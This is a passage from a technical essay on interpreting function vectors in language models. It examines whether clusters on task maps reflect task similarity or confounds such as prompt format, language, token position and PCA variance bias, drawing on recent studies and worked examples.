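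Todd and colleagues' collection of tasks is well suited to comparing the effects of input type and output type. Landmark–country and park–country both return countries, country–capital and country–currency both take countries as input, and the tasks that return the next and previous items in a list share both types. If pairs that share an output type are consistently closer together than pairs that share an input type, output type matters more. The tasks that return a famous person's instrument, sport and occupation would add three more pairs with the same input type.

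Tasks that share words can still be told apart. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify the task from a single hidden state. Accuracy stayed high for nine tasks on lists of ordinary words, such as picking the first word or reversing the list. These tasks differ in how many words the list and the answer contain, but a classifier given only those two numbers would be right at most five times in nine. The model's hidden states must therefore also contain information about the operation.

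### Prompt format

Of the competing explanations for a cluster, a shared format has the strongest evidence. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) compared function vectors for antonyms and semantic categories in Llama 3.1. The vectors grouped by relation, even across languages, when the questions were open-ended, but vectors for the two relations formed a single group when the questions were multiple-choice.

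The researchers' multiple-choice prompts differed from the open-ended ones in several ways. The answer was a letter instead of a word, and it was already in the prompt, so the model had to select it rather than produce it from memory. They compared how strongly individual heads reflected each property and found the clearest signal for the type of task, which they interpret as selecting an answer versus generating one.

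Prompt format can put function vectors in the same cluster. In a 2026 study, Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for one relation were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine of 0.90. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, so the letters alone did not cause the grouping. Other differences between the formats remained, including whether the answer appeared in the prompt and the number of examples, which was three for multiple choice and five for open-ended questions.

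The task component could be the same in every format and still produce these cosines. If the format component is three times as long as the task components, the earlier formula for a shared component gives two different tasks in the same format a cosine of 0.90. If all the components are at right angles, the same task in two formats has a cosine of only 0.10, even though its task component is identical in both.

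Opiełka and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from three heads that matter in all three formats. Among multiple-choice prompts, the heads' outputs grouped by relation, but outputs for the same relation in different formats were again nearly perpendicular. The researchers infer that no format-independent representation of the task is linearly accessible in these heads. This doesn't follow from the cosines alone, for the reason above. Subtracting each format's mean before computing the cosines would distinguish a large format component from a task component that changes with format.

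Another of their experiments suggests that something useful does carry over between formats. They took head outputs from intact prompts in one format and inserted them, one head at a time, into spoiled prompts in another. The best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average from multiple-choice to English open-ended prompts, and by 0.41 from French to English open-ended prompts. From open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the gain was at most 0.02.

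#### Concept vectors

To find the heads that group prompts by relation regardless of format, Opiełka and colleagues computed the cosine between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They ranked the heads by how well these cosines matched a table with 1 for pairs showing the same relation and 0 for all other pairs. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

Concept vectors from different formats grouped by relation, though vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine of 0.55. The grouping by itself is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the heads for this property from thousands of candidates. Injecting the vectors is a better test. The prompts mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations, and the model tended to continue with a translation. For the query "salty", a concept vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet"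 by 49 percentage points, and concept vectors from French and multiple-choice prompts raised it by 54 and 35 points. The English function vector raised it by 56 points, but the French one promoted French antonyms and the multiple-choice one promoted an opening bracket.

A map of concept vectors would therefore group them more by relation, but these vectors do little to make a model perform a task when the prompt has no examples. In the 2025 study, the 70-billion-parameter model reached 58% accuracy on such prompts with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors. Concept vectors seem to work only when the prompt already demonstrates the relation.

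Some relations had no common cluster even among concept vectors. The vectors for "next" and "previous" grouped by material, such as familiar lists, letters or words. For these relations, no head scored above 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best head on the other relations. Yet the model correctly answered 98% of questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about arbitrary sequences. Two vectors can therefore be far apart even when a person would describe both tasks in the same words and the model performs both reasonably well.

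#### Language

The French antonyms in this experiment suggest that language is a separate component of function vectors. In the larger models, vectors from French prompts also raised the probability of the French translation, and vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much. The effect was negligible in the smaller models. The researchers conclude that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or foreign-language output. A cluster of translation tasks might reflect this signal, in which case French antonyms should lie near the cluster too.

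#### Evidence that format matters less

Nadaf tested eight templates per task, including natural sentences, questions and expressions such as "antonym(X) =", and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, antonym vectors scored 73.8% with the template they came from and 74.4% with other templates. Across all tasks, vectors worked about equally well in templates of the same style (42.4%) and of a different style (43.8%).

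The two sets of results are compatible. Nadaf's templates are all open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Each vector is also a difference between prompts with and without demonstrations, and if both kinds use the same template, the subtraction removes much of the template's contribution. Every template also contains a word such as "antonym" or "capital", which gives the model a strong hint about the task before the injection. Nadaf's results are good evidence that the wording of an open-ended prompt need not stop a vector from working, but they don't show that vectors from different kinds of question lie close together.

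### Where the researcher reads the vector

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. both took their vectors from the position just before the answer. Li et al. tested other positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In prompts with alternating "Q:" and "A:" lines, they took the hidden state at each format token and injected it at the matching token of a prompt without examples. On most tasks, only the state at the colon after "A" made the model perform the task. The states at the other format tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A") gave near-zero accuracy.

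A classifier could still identify the task almost perfectly at each of these tokens. A plot of states from the "Q" token could therefore show well-separated task clusters even though injecting those states has no effect. The clusters would reflect real differences between the model's states on different tasks, but they would not show that those states can make the model perform a task.

If a researcher takes the vectors for some tasks at the colon after "Q" and for others at the colon after "A", position can become the largest difference on the plot. Different last tokens can have the same effect even when every vector comes from the end of its prompt. In the sample prompts that Opiełka and colleagues print, an open-ended prompt ends in a colon and a multiple-choice prompt ends in an opening bracket. The version with words as answers also ends in a colon, so the bracket is unlikely to explain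 the whole format effect.

Position also determines how much of a longer task the vector covers. Li and colleagues asked models for several answers in a row, such as an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The state at the colon after "A" mostly supported only the first answer. States at the commas before the later answers restored between 20% and 46% of the answers that followed, while the colon state restored less than 1% when injected at the same commas. On a t-SNE plot of the largest model, chains that began with antonyms lay close to the simple antonym task, probably because the colon comes before the antonym. Vectors read at the last comma might lie elsewhere.

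PCA can also remove task information from a state taken at the right position. In the largest model, a classifier trained on the other tokens identified 75% of list operations from the state at the colon after "A". When Li and colleagues kept only the top 20 principal components of that state, accuracy on list operations fell to 35%, while accuracy on the other tasks stayed at 100%. Some list operations could therefore overlap on a two-dimensional plot because it omits the components that distinguish them.

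### Two tasks in two formats

A crossed design separates the effect of the task from the effect of the format. For example, a researcher could extract one vector for antonyms and one for plurals from open-ended prompts, then do the same with multiple-choice prompts. These four vectors form six pairs, of which two share a task, two share a format and two share neither. The table gives invented distances for three possible outcomes. In each outcome, the two pairs of each kind are equally far apart.

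| Pair | Task matters more | Format matters more, same task difference | Format matters more, unrelated task differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different format | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Same format, different task | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Both different | 12.65 | 12.65 | 12 |

If the distances depended mostly on how the model represents the task, the vectors for one task would stay close across formats, as in the first column of distances. In the other two columns, antonyms and plurals form a tight pair within each format, so a map with only one format would show them as neighbours. Their closeness on that map would be weak evidence that the model groups antonyms with plurals.

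The last two columns differ only in the pairs that share nothing. These pairs show whether the difference between antonyms and plurals is the same in both formats. Write $A_o$ and $A_m$ for the open-ended and multiple-choice antonym vectors, and $P_o$ and $P_m$ for the plurals. For any four vectors,

$$(A_o-P_o)^\top(A_m-P_m)=\tfrac12\left(\|A_o-P_m\|^2+\|A_m-P_o\|^2-\|A_o-A_m\|^2-\|P_o-P_m\|^2\right).$$

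When both pairs of each kind are equally far apart, the cosine between the two task differences is

$$\frac{D_{\text{neither}}^2-D_{\text{same task}}^2}{D_{\text{same format}}^2}.$$

In the middle column of distances, this is (160 − 144)/16 = 1, so moving from plurals to antonyms changes the vector in the same way in both formats. In the last column, it is (144 − 144)/16 = 0, so the change in one format is unrelated to the change in the other. The raw distances in the two columns are almost the same, but only the middle column is consistent with a task component that doesn't depend on format.

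A PCA plot might not show this difference. The vectors in the middle column form a flat 12 by 4 rectangle. Those in the last column span three dimensions, but a two-dimensional plot can keep 95% of their variance and show a rectangle of about 11.7 by 2.8. The researcher should therefore compute the cosine from the full vectors. If extraction noise is equally large for all four vectors, it cancels in the numerator, but the researcher has to subtract it from the denominator.

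Two tasks can illustrate the method but can't support a general claim. With seven relations, the researcher can subtract each format's mean and check whether a relation's nearest neighbour in the other format is the same relation, which would happen by chance one time in seven. The same design can test the effects of language, the last token, the position where the vector is read, and the use of instructions instead of demonstrations.

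Output words are harder to vary independently of the task. A sentiment task can use any pair of labels, but the answers in a capital-naming task have to be capitals. Replacing them with currencies would make it a different task.

### Whether format is part of the function

This difficulty leads to a reasonable objection to the whole search for competing explanations, which is that the output type or format may be part of the function as the model represents it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe a function vector as representing "antonym in MC format" rather than "antonym". Answering a multiple-choice question requires the model to compare the options and pick one, which is a different computation from recalling an opposite. Likewise, returning the name of a country is part of both the landmark and the park task, much as a return type is part of a function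 in a programming language.

The objection is convincing where the property changes what the model has to do. It also fits the result for multiple-choice prompts with words as answers, because the model still has to choose from a list. It is much weaker for incidental features, such as whether a prompt uses "Q:" or "Input:". Todd and colleagues took all their vectors from one template, and the vectors still worked in many prompts with different labels and separators. A cluster that appeared only with one set of labels would therefore be weak evidence about the function.

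If landmark–country and park–country are close because both return countries, the model may well group tasks by output type. Their closeness wouldn't show that the model looks up landmarks and parks in the same way, or that it has a general category of geographical knowledge. If output type explains the cluster, the cluster should also include a task that returns countries for a different reason, such as naming the country where a company has its headquarters, and exclude a geographical task with other answers, such as naming the river that runs through a city.

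## Whether the model treats nearby functions alike

Suppose the landmark–country and park–country vectors still lie close together after a researcher has ruled out shared wording, language and token position. It is tempting to conclude that the model treats the two functions as similar. That conclusion takes four steps:

- the points are close on the plot;
- so the vectors are close in the full space;
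- so the later layers respond to them alike;
- so the model treats the functions as similar.

Two function vectors that look close in a plot may be far apart in the full space, because a linear projection can hide any amount of distance. This is easy to check, since the researcher has the full vectors and can compute the true distance. It is harder to check whether the model's later layers treat the two vectors alike, because the distance between the vectors contains no information about the layers that use them.

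### A later layer that reads one coordinate

The PCA plot of the four vectors from the earlier sections, $A=(10,0,3)$, $B=(10,0,-3)$, $C=(-10,1,0)$ and $D=(-10,-1,0)$, keeps the first and third coordinates. Suppose a later layer computes $s = 5x_2$, where $x_2$ is the second coordinate, and outputs "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and "no" otherwise.

| Pair | Distance on the plot | True distance | Probability of "yes" |
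|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 50% and 50% |
| C and D | 0 | 2 | 99.3% and 0.7% |
| A and C | 20.22 | 20.25 | 50% and 99.3% |

$C$ and $D$ coincide on a plot that shows 99.5% of the variance, but the model gives them opposite answers, while $A$ and $B$ are 6 apart and behave identically. Measuring distances in the full space doesn't help much, because $C$ and $D$ are still the closest pair of the four and still differ most in behaviour.

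### The reply from continuity

A transformer's layers compute a continuous function, so vectors that are close enough must produce similar outputs, but how close they need to be depends on the direction in which they differ. In the example, the probability of "yes" changes by at most 1.25 per unit of distance, so two vectors have to be within 0.008 of each other to guarantee that their probabilities differ by no more than one percentage point. On a plot 10 centimetres wide that spans the 20 units from left to right, this distance is 0.04 millimetres. Two vectors that differ only in the first and third coordinates produce the same answer however far apart they are.

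The same holds approximately for a real model. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the hidden state. A small difference $w$ between two vectors changes the scores by about $Jw$, and the size of the change is

$$\|Jw\| = \sqrt{w^\top J^\top J\,w}.$$

In the example, $J$ is the single row $(0,5,0)$. In a language model, $J$ has thousands of rows and columns and changes from query to query, so two vectors may be interchangeable for one query but not for another.

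Continuity is a stronger argument that the model treats nearby vectors alike if the difference between them is random. In 4,096 dimensions, about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically falls along any given direction. A random difference of length 2 would change $s$ by about 0.16, enough to move a probability from 50% to 54%. The difference between $C$ and $D$ has the same length but changes $s$ by 10. Extraction noise may be like the random difference, but the difference between two tasks probably isn't. If two tasks require different answers to the same query and the model gets both right, its later layers must be sensitive to something that distinguishes the tasks.

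For the same reason, the distance between repeated extractions of one task is not a safe threshold for deciding that the model treats two tasks alike. Extractions from different examples may be 3 apart and work equally well, while two tasks that are 3 apart may differ in a direction that has a large effect.

Continuity also applies only to the model's word probabilities. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the vector can change which one the model produces.

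### Features with little variance

Trained networks can also depend on directions with little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 bits. The easy question was whether one particular bit was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, and both answers came from the same final layer, so the two features were equally important to the networks' behaviour. But in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance just before that layer, and the hard one for around 5%.

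On the first two principal components, the states formed two clean clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. The hard feature had no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, a network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They could also reverse either answer without affecting the other by shifting the states along the direction that separates the two values of the corresponding feature. Reversing the hard answer took a much smaller shift. As with the second coordinate in the example, a small distance along the hard feature can completely change the answer.

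t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. After the researchers added more easy features to the training, the hard one was difficult to find on t-SNE plots too.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by measuring the distances between each network's states for different inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Some networks trained on the same hard questions looked less similar to each other than to networks that answered only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same results.

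The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which can spread the feature's variance over more directions.

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences, and the result is probably the most relevant one for function vectors. Near the output, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, had more variance than features with two values, such as whether that noun was singular or plural. If large language models have the same bias, differences in output vocabulary will take up much more of a task map than a two-way difference, such as whether to move forwards or backwards through a list.

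The bias sometimes reverses. In one type of image network, shape was the slowest property to learn but had the most variance. The small networks ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A researcher therefore can't correct a map by assuming that simple differences always look too large. These experiments are good evidence that variance can be a poor guide to importance. But they compare a network's states for different inputs, not vectors for different tasks, so they don't show how misleading any particular map of function vectors is.

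### Four senses of "similar"

Even if the later layers respond similarly to two vectors, the claim that the model treats the functions as similar could mean several things.

| Sense | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | how often the answers agree on shared inputs | the tasks may share few inputs |
| Same components | overlap between the heads with the largest causal effect on each task | one set of heads for all tasks makes the overlap complete |
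| Same errors | whether the model fails on the same inputs more often than chance predicts | some inputs are hard for every task |
| Interchangeable under injection | accuracy on one task with the other task's vector | both vectors may fail |

The landmark–country and park–country functions share almost no inputs, so comparing their answers directly is of little use. But if the landmark vector makes the model answer "United States" to "Yellowstone" as reliably as the park vector does, the two vectors are interchangeable for that query, though the model might still look up landmarks and parks in different ways.

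Comparing components requires a separate causal score for each task, because Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task.

Errors are easiest to compare when tasks have the same inputs, as country–capital and country–currency do. If the model gets 80% of the countries right on each task, the outcomes will match for 68% of countries by chance (64% both right and 4% both wrong). A match rate well above 68% would show that the errors are related. But the model may be inaccurate about some small countries in general, so the researcher should also compare the errors with those on an unrelated task about the same countries.

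Injecting one task's vector while the model performs the other task is the most direct test of whether the later layers respond alike to both vectors. The score divides the accuracy with the other task's vector by the accuracy with the task's own vector. This comparison is fair only if each vector works on its own task. Testing both directions matters because a vector for a broad task may work on a narrow one without the reverse being true.

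### Functions compared by their complete tables

One way to check a map is to compare it with a measure of similarity that doesn't use vectors. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) constructed such a measure for 100 functions that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or copying its first bit to every position. There are only 256 possible inputs, so they could compare the functions by their complete input–output tables.

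The simplest comparison counts the inputs on which two functions give different outputs. For 99 of the functions, this count averages 244 out of 256, so most pairs look almost completely different. To group the functions, Breslow and colleagues therefore used a distance that also depends on how different the outputs are. The distance $\delta$ between two output strings is the smallest number of steps that turns one into the other. A step changes one bit, rotates the string by one place or flips every bit. The similarity and distance between functions $f$ and $g$ are

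$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{1}{256}\sum_b e^{-\delta(f(b),g(b))^2/4}, \qquad D(f,g)=\sqrt{-4\log \mathrm{sim}(f,g)}.$$

If $\delta$ is the same for every input, $D$ equals $\delta$. For example, copying a string and flipping all its bits give different outputs for all 256 inputs, but a single step turns one output into the other, so $D$ is only 1.

Breslow and colleagues also merged functions that differ only in direction, which reduced the 99 functions to 62 groups. Rotating a string left and rotating it right therefore count as one function in the clustering, although their outputs differ on 252 of the 256 inputs. They then applied multidimensional scaling to the distances and found clusters in the resulting 36 dimensions. A standard heuristic indicated five clusters, but after inspecting the alternatives they chose seven, including bit reversal, bit inversion and local shifts.

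This measure of similarity doesn't depend on any model's vectors, but it does depend on which differences someone considers small. Left and right rotation are far apart if "similar" means giving the same answers, but close together if it means performing the same kind of operation. Two people using the same tables could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same map.

The functions would be a good test set for function vectors. In the language version, every prompt has the same layout and uses random digits for 0 and 1, so most of the properties that can produce a cluster are the same for all tasks. One exception is the range of outputs, which is much narrower for some functions, such as those that output only all-zero and all-one strings. A researcher could extract a vector for each of the 62 groups and correlate the 1,891 distances between vectors with the distances from the tables.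 To test whether the correlation is stronger than chance, the researcher would shuffle whole functions, because pairs that share a function aren't independent.

The main obstacle to testing this is the models' low accuracy. With 64 examples, Qwen3-14B, the largest language model that Breslow and colleagues tested, averaged 30.0% accuracy, compared with 16.1% when they shuffled the outputs among the examples. The vectors for many of these functions might contain little about the operation, so the comparison should include only functions that the model clearly learns from the examples.

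Most language tasks have no complete table. For example, nobody can list every word that has an antonym. A researcher can instead run both tasks on the same sample of inputs and compare the model's answers.

### Next item and previous item

Distance is hardest to read as similarity when one task is to name the next item in a familiar sequence and the other is to name the previous item. For the input "Wednesday", the answers are "Thursday" and "Tuesday". Both tasks have the same inputs and the same set of output words, and they can have the same prompt format and last token. They can therefore share everything that tends to bring function vectors together, but they never have the same answer for a day of the week.

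Todd and colleagues have both tasks in their collection, but they report how the model behaves when they inject vectors, not how far apart the two tasks' vectors are. The same behaviour could occur if the vectors were far apart, or if they were very close but differed in a direction that has a large effect on the later layers, as $C$ and $D$ do. The concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues extracted for "next" and "previous" grouped by material rather than by relation, so it is plausible that vectors from the same list are very close.

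Write $c$ for the average of the two vectors and $d$ for half their difference, so that

$$v_{\text{next}} = c + d, \qquad v_{\text{previous}} = c - d.$$

If $d$ is at right angles to $c$ and a tenth as long, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.98. The common part $c$ could encode the instruction to name a neighbouring day, while $d$ determines the direction. If so, injecting $c$ alone after "Wednesday" should give "Tuesday" and "Thursday" similar probabilities, and adding or subtracting $d$ should determine which is more likely. If $c$ alone produces unrelated words, the two vectors may work in different ways despite being close.

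Whether the model treats finding the next date and finding the previous date as similar tasks would depend on what "similar" means. The model might use the same attention heads for both and confuse one with the other when it makes a mistake. But if each vector works on its own task, the two vectors are not interchangeable, and an application that needs the next date would fail with the vector for the previous one. A caption that says only that the model "represents the tasks similarly" leaves out this difference.

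### Instructions and demonstrations

The inference can also fail in the other direction, since vectors for the same task may be far apart. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts that demonstrate a task with prompts that describe it. For example, a demonstration prompt lists countries with their capitals before the query, while an instruction prompt asks the model to map a country to its capital, and both should lead to the same answer.

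Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from instructions by adapting the causal measure that Todd and colleagues used for demonstrations. They had a large Llama model write candidate instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task. To spoil a prompt, they replaced the instruction with text that didn't describe the task, whereas Todd and colleagues had shuffled the answers. The replacement was a sequence of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They built the instruction vector from the 20 heads with the highest causal scores.

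On prompts with no examples or instructions, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the selected heads differed from those selected with demonstrations. The two sets of 20 had seven heads in common in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Random sets of 20 would have fewer than one in common on average, so the overlap is far above chance.

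Davidson and colleagues compared the average outputs of the heads that both sets shared. Short and long instructions gave more similar outputs than instructions and demonstrations did, and similarity generally increased in later layers. Extra training to follow instructions did not make the demonstration and instruction outputs more alike.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs on the other kind. All the mixed vectors worked less well than the ordinary ones. Accuracy usually fell less when heads selected with instructions were combined with outputs from demonstrations than with the reverse combination. They conclude that the model relies on partly overlapping mechanisms, and that the heads important for instructions play a minor role in learning from demonstrations.

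Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which the paper takes as evidence that the two contain complementary information. This result is weaker than the one about the heads, because in some models and conditions adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger intervention. The base version of Llama 3.1 was an exception to the general pattern, and its injection layer seemed to be a poor choice.

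On a plot, the instruction and demonstration vectors for capitals could be far apart even though the model gives the same answers for both. Part of that distance would come from summing the outputs of different sets of heads. Using one set for both kinds of prompt would remove that part, but the vectors for one kind would then probably work less well.

The experiments don't rule out a common representation. Davidson and colleagues point out that they can show only that their method didn't find one, and that their tasks are simple. A shared representation could exist in other components or at other tokens, so separate points for the two prompts would be poor evidence that the model treats naming capitals as two functions.

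### When similar representations guarantee similar functions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives a precise theoretical account of how the two kinds of similarity are related. It considers two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of the same inputs $X$, such as the states of two networks. It calls them functionally similar for a task with answers $Y$ when $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$, the information about $Y$ that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$, is zero, and so is $I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)$. Representational similarity is the same condition with $X$ in place of $Y$.

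Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answers are a fixed function of the input. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about any answer computed from it. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two representations can contain the same information about the answers but different information about irrelevant details. For example, two networks might both recognise a dog while only one retains the colour of the background.

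Almudévar and Ortega tested whether layers with similar representations also function alike, using 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. To measure representational similarity, they fitted a map from one layer's states to the other's and computed the share of variance it predicted. To measure functional similarity, they used a fitted map to feed one network's states into the remaining layers of another, then compared the resulting accuracy with the second network's own accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. But functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low. Accuracy often transferred well in only one direction, so a test in one direction is not enough. They did not test transformers or language models.

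This result does not justify reading a cluster of tasks as a group of similar functions. The theorem compares two sets of vectors for the same inputs, whereas a task map compares individual vectors within one set. The theorem would be more relevant to comparing all the demonstration vectors with all the instruction vectors for the same tasks. Even then, the guarantee has to be applied with care, as two small changes to the four vectors show.

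Suppose we first set the second coordinate of every vector to zero. The remaining coordinates predict 418/420 of the original variance, so representational similarity is 0.995. But the later layer now gives $C$ and $D$ the same probability, 50%. The theorem requires complete recovery, and vectors that score very close to 1 can still lack the one feature that determines the answer.

If we instead restore the second coordinate and reverse its sign, each set of vectors predicts the other perfectly, because a fitted map only has to reverse the sign again. The model's later layer contains no such map, so it gives the new $C$ a probability of 0.7% and the new $D$ 99.3%, exactly the wrong way round. The relevant test of a claim about how a model uses its function vectors is to inject them without a fitted map.

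## Cases in which the layout was tested by intervention

Swapping one task's vector for another's shows whether the vectors carry the tasks, but it reveals little about the layout of a plot, because the swap can succeed however the points are arranged. To test the layout, a researcher has to move a vector along a plotted direction and predict what the model will do at the new position. Several studies have followed a plot or a geometric claim with one of these two kinds of experiment, mostly using small transformers trained on tasks so simple that researchers can calculate the correct output.

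### Swapping vectors between clusters

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities fully describes each task.

With 64 chains, the trained model works out which chain produced a sequence and predicts from that chain's table. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

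$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ the task vector. The last feed-forward network combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next symbol. On a t-SNE plot, the task vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and well-separated clusters for the different chains later.

They then ran the model on a sequence from chain A but replaced its task vector with one from chain B. The model's predictions followed B's table. The current symbol still came from the A sequence, because it reaches the last network by another route, so the model had to look it up in B's table. The vector therefore carries the rule, not just a particular answer.

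This is good evidence that the clusters correspond to tasks the model uses, but it doesn't show that neighbouring clusters stand for similar chains, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Gibson and colleagues found that the task vectors represent how probable each chain is, given the sequence so far, rather than the frequencies of the symbol pairs. After a long sequence, the model is nearly certain of one chain, and being certain of chain 5 is no more similar to being certain of chain 6 than to being certain of chain 60. A test of the layout would compare the distances between task vectors with the differences between the tables.

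### Moving along a line or a curve

Positions are easier to test when the tasks differ by a number. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer that learn to add a fixed offset. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", the model should answer 6, because the offset is 4. The offsets in training were 1, 4, 7 and so on. For each offset, the researchers averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 sequences and used this average as the task vector.

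For 4, 8 and 16 offsets, the first principal component accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance, and the vectors lay along it in numerical order. With 16 evenly spaced vectors, the remaining variance, though less than 0.1%, means two of them could still differ in other directions by up to about 0.8 times the gap between neighbours.

To see whether the position on the line matters, the researchers mixed the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, $t_1$ and $t_K$, and steered the model with

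$$t(\beta) = (1-\beta)\,t_1 + \beta\,t_K.$$

If the line represents the offset, the model should now add $(1-\beta)k_1 + \beta k_K$. For example, if the offsets run from 1 to 10, a point a third of the way along the line should make the model add 4. The model's top answer usually matched this prediction, and the predicted answer was almost always among its top three. A model that switched from one task to the other at some point on the line would have added only 1 or 10.

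In another version of the experiment in the same paper, the model is given points on a circle with a radius between 1 and 4 and predicts the next point. The predicted point's distance from the centre shows which radius the model is using. The vectors for 24 radii lay in order of radius on a smooth curve, and two components accounted for 94–97% of the variance, depending on how many radii the model had trained on.

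Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest radii gives points on the straight line between the ends of the curve, not on the curve. The model's output radius was still closer to the intended radius than to the smallest or largest. The bend may therefore matter little to the later computation, much like the second axis of an arch. But this criterion is loose, since an output radius half a unit too large would meet it over much of the range. Injecting the actual vector for each intermediate radius would give a better comparison.

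The shape also depended on the set of tasks. When the researchers trained a model on 32 offsets spaced only 1 apart, its accuracy was about 90% and its task vectors formed a small helix, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. Two components now explained 84.5% of the variance. A straight path between the first and last offsets would leave the helix, so steering that worked along the line may not work here.

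### When PCA finds tokens instead of tasks

In these plots, every point is an average for one task. PCA on individual hidden states can fail in a way that averaging partly hides. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined this in a six-layer transformer trained on three Markov chains with six symbols. In the middle layers, a hidden state late in a sequence was close to a sum,

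$$h \approx \mu + \theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{token}},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\theta$ depends on the chain and $\nu$ on the current symbol. The three vectors $\theta$ are the task vectors. The usual estimate of each is a class mean, the average state for one chain minus the overall average.

Pooled PCA finds the directions of greatest variance across all the states, whatever its source. Suppose two tasks shift the state by 2 to the left or right, and two possible last tokens shift it by 3 up or down. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance is 4 horizontally and 9 vertically, so the first component is vertical. Plotting the states along it shows two tight groups, one for each token, each containing both tasks.

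The two effects need not be at right angles. If the tokens shift the state by $\pm(1.8, 2.4)$, also a shift of length 3, the first component lies 40° from the task direction and 13° from the token direction, so it mixes the two effects. Per-token PCA avoids this by subtracting from each state the mean of all states with the same last token. In the example, this leaves only the shifts of 2 to the left or right, and the first component is the task direction.

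Yan and colleagues compared these methods at a layer where tokens and tasks contributed similar amounts of variance. After each PCA, they used k-means, which divides points into a given number of groups, to find one vector per chain. To test the vectors, they replaced only the part of the hidden state in the plane of the three task vectors with a random mixture of those vectors. Because they knew the chains' tables, they could calculate the predictions each mixture should produce. The last column gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the calculated ones. This divergence is zero for a perfect match and was about 0.23 before steering.

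| Source of the vectors | Fit to hidden states ($R^2$) | Names the most probable chain | Divergence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.90 | 100% | 0.062 |
| Per-token PCA | 0.90 | 100% | 0.063 |
| Pooled PCA | 0.81 | 100% | 0.093 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.58 | 72% | 0.223 |

Per-token PCA recovered nearly the same vectors as the class means without using task labels, which is strong evidence that the task directions are a property of the hidden states. The random vectors serve as a baseline for the other columns. Their $R^2$ of 0.58 probably comes mostly from the token part, which is the same for every method.

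The result for pooled PCA matters most for reading plots because it shows that perfect clusters don't guarantee that the vectors at their centres are right. Each of its clusters contained sequences from a single chain, yet its vectors steered the model less accurately. In a second model, trained on 64 additional rare chains, the vectors from pooled PCA identified the most probable chain only 51% of the time, compared with 99% for per-token PCA.

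Part of this problem doesn't arise for function vectors when every prompt ends in the same separator, because pooled and per-token PCA are then identical. The problem returns when a researcher pools states from several positions or uses templates with different endings. If each task has its own last token, per-token PCA can't fix it, because subtracting the token means would also remove the differences between the tasks.

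#### The right plane with the wrong corners

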